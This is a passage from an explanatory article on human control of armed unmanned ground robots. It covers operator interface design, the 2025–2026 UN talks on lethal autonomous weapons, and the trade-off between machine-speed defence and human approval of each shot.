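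Puscas warns that designers may take "readily understandable" to mean "simple". A screen with one green light is easy to read but may hide the reason a weapon is about to fire. She puts more weight on whether operators can see what the system is doing, predict how it will behave and influence it. She also relays recommendations that interfaces show which mode the automation is in, when it is reaching its limits and how to switch to manual control. On an armed UGV, the screen might show "gun locked, link weak" or "gun following target, waiting for approval".

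The SIPRI and Red Cross report recommends displays that suit the operator's surroundings and skill, help him understand the wider situation and let him concentrate on his main task instead of moving the machine. It suggests showing how accurate the information is likely to be, perhaps with colours. It also states that supervision requires constant awareness and enough time to intervene. The time requirement is the most useful for testing a design because a crew can measure it with a stopwatch. A control unit could have a clear display and a large stop button and still leave the operator too little time to intervene, as in the road example.

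Countries have discussed rules for human control of autonomous weapons at the UN for over a decade, under a 1980 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by a group of government experts of elements for a possible agreement, said that countries should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and try to prevent automation bias. It also called for limits on targets, duration, area and the number of attacks. Under the draft, crews should be able to deactivate weapons "in a timely manner", or the weapons should be able to disable themselves. The draft didn't specify how many seconds would count as timely.

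The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement, but no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. All four matter to an operator deciding whether to trust a recommendation. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* says that the text is non-binding and that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgement. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week, the group's chair summarises the measures on human control, risk and accountability without mentioning interfaces.

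Governments disagree about what human control requires. Just before the report's adoption, Türkiye said it did not understand the text to require constant direct control. According to an automatic UN transcript, Türkiye also understood that weapons could perform autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand. Russia told the later meeting that each state should choose its own forms of control. On these views, a country could claim human control over a gun that fires by itself within preset limits, even if nobody could stop it in time.

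The chair also explained that the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it to do. An armed UGV that can select and attack targets by itself might therefore fall within the definition even if its crew normally aims it by hand. A Droid whose software only draws boxes would not, as long as a person really chooses each target.

In November 2026, the treaty's members gave the experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding rules, while LB.ua, citing The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported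 or were open to a new protocol. The 2026 talks therefore created no new legal duty to give an operator a particular display or a minimum time to intervene, though existing humanitarian law still applies to whoever uses the weapon.

### Machine speed or human speed

The strongest military case for speed comes from threats that people can't react to in time. Boulanin and colleagues report that armed forces typically let existing weapons attack by themselves against such threats, for example incoming missiles. Some vehicles have systems that automatically defend them against anti-tank rockets. If a robot first detects an FPV drone 100 metres away, flying towards it at 20 metres a second, the operator has five seconds. That isn't enough time to approve a shot, even if he needs only half as long as in the road example.

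Jamming strengthens this case, because an operator can't approve anything without a link. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm under humanitarian law. It gave no figures to support this at the September meeting, and a faster weapon would cause less harm only if it also chose its targets well.

Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that autonomous systems may need to be designed and used at human speed. The law requires judgements about each situation, such as whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm, and she argues that people must make them. A commander can't make that judgement about a street he hasn't seen today just by having approved the weapon's settings last week.

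An unmanned robot can often wait for an operator's approval where a soldier couldn't. If it holds fire until the operator can see whether someone is surrendering, the army risks a machine, while the soldier it replaces would have risked his life. Small Wars Journal puts the cost of a ground robot like the Droid at $10,000 to $30,000. This argument is much weaker if the robot is carrying a casualty or protecting infantry nearby. Supporters of speed can also reply that the enemy won't wait, so the robot may lose the position it is guarding, and infantry may die retaking it.

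A crew can also gain time without giving up the decision. It can place sensors further forward, keep the robot behind cover while the operator looks, or choose a gun position with an early view of an approaching enemy. If these measures give the operator 60 seconds instead of 10, he can follow the slower procedure and still fire in time. They don't help against a drone that appears at the last moment.

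The type of target therefore matters more than speed alone. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and tanks. Under such a rule, a ground robot might defend itself automatically against attack drones but need a person's approval to fire at soldiers. The crew would still have to limit the directions in which the robot could fire, because machine-gun bullets that miss a drone can land kilometres away. They would also have to keep the robot from shooting down the friendly drone that guides it from overhead.
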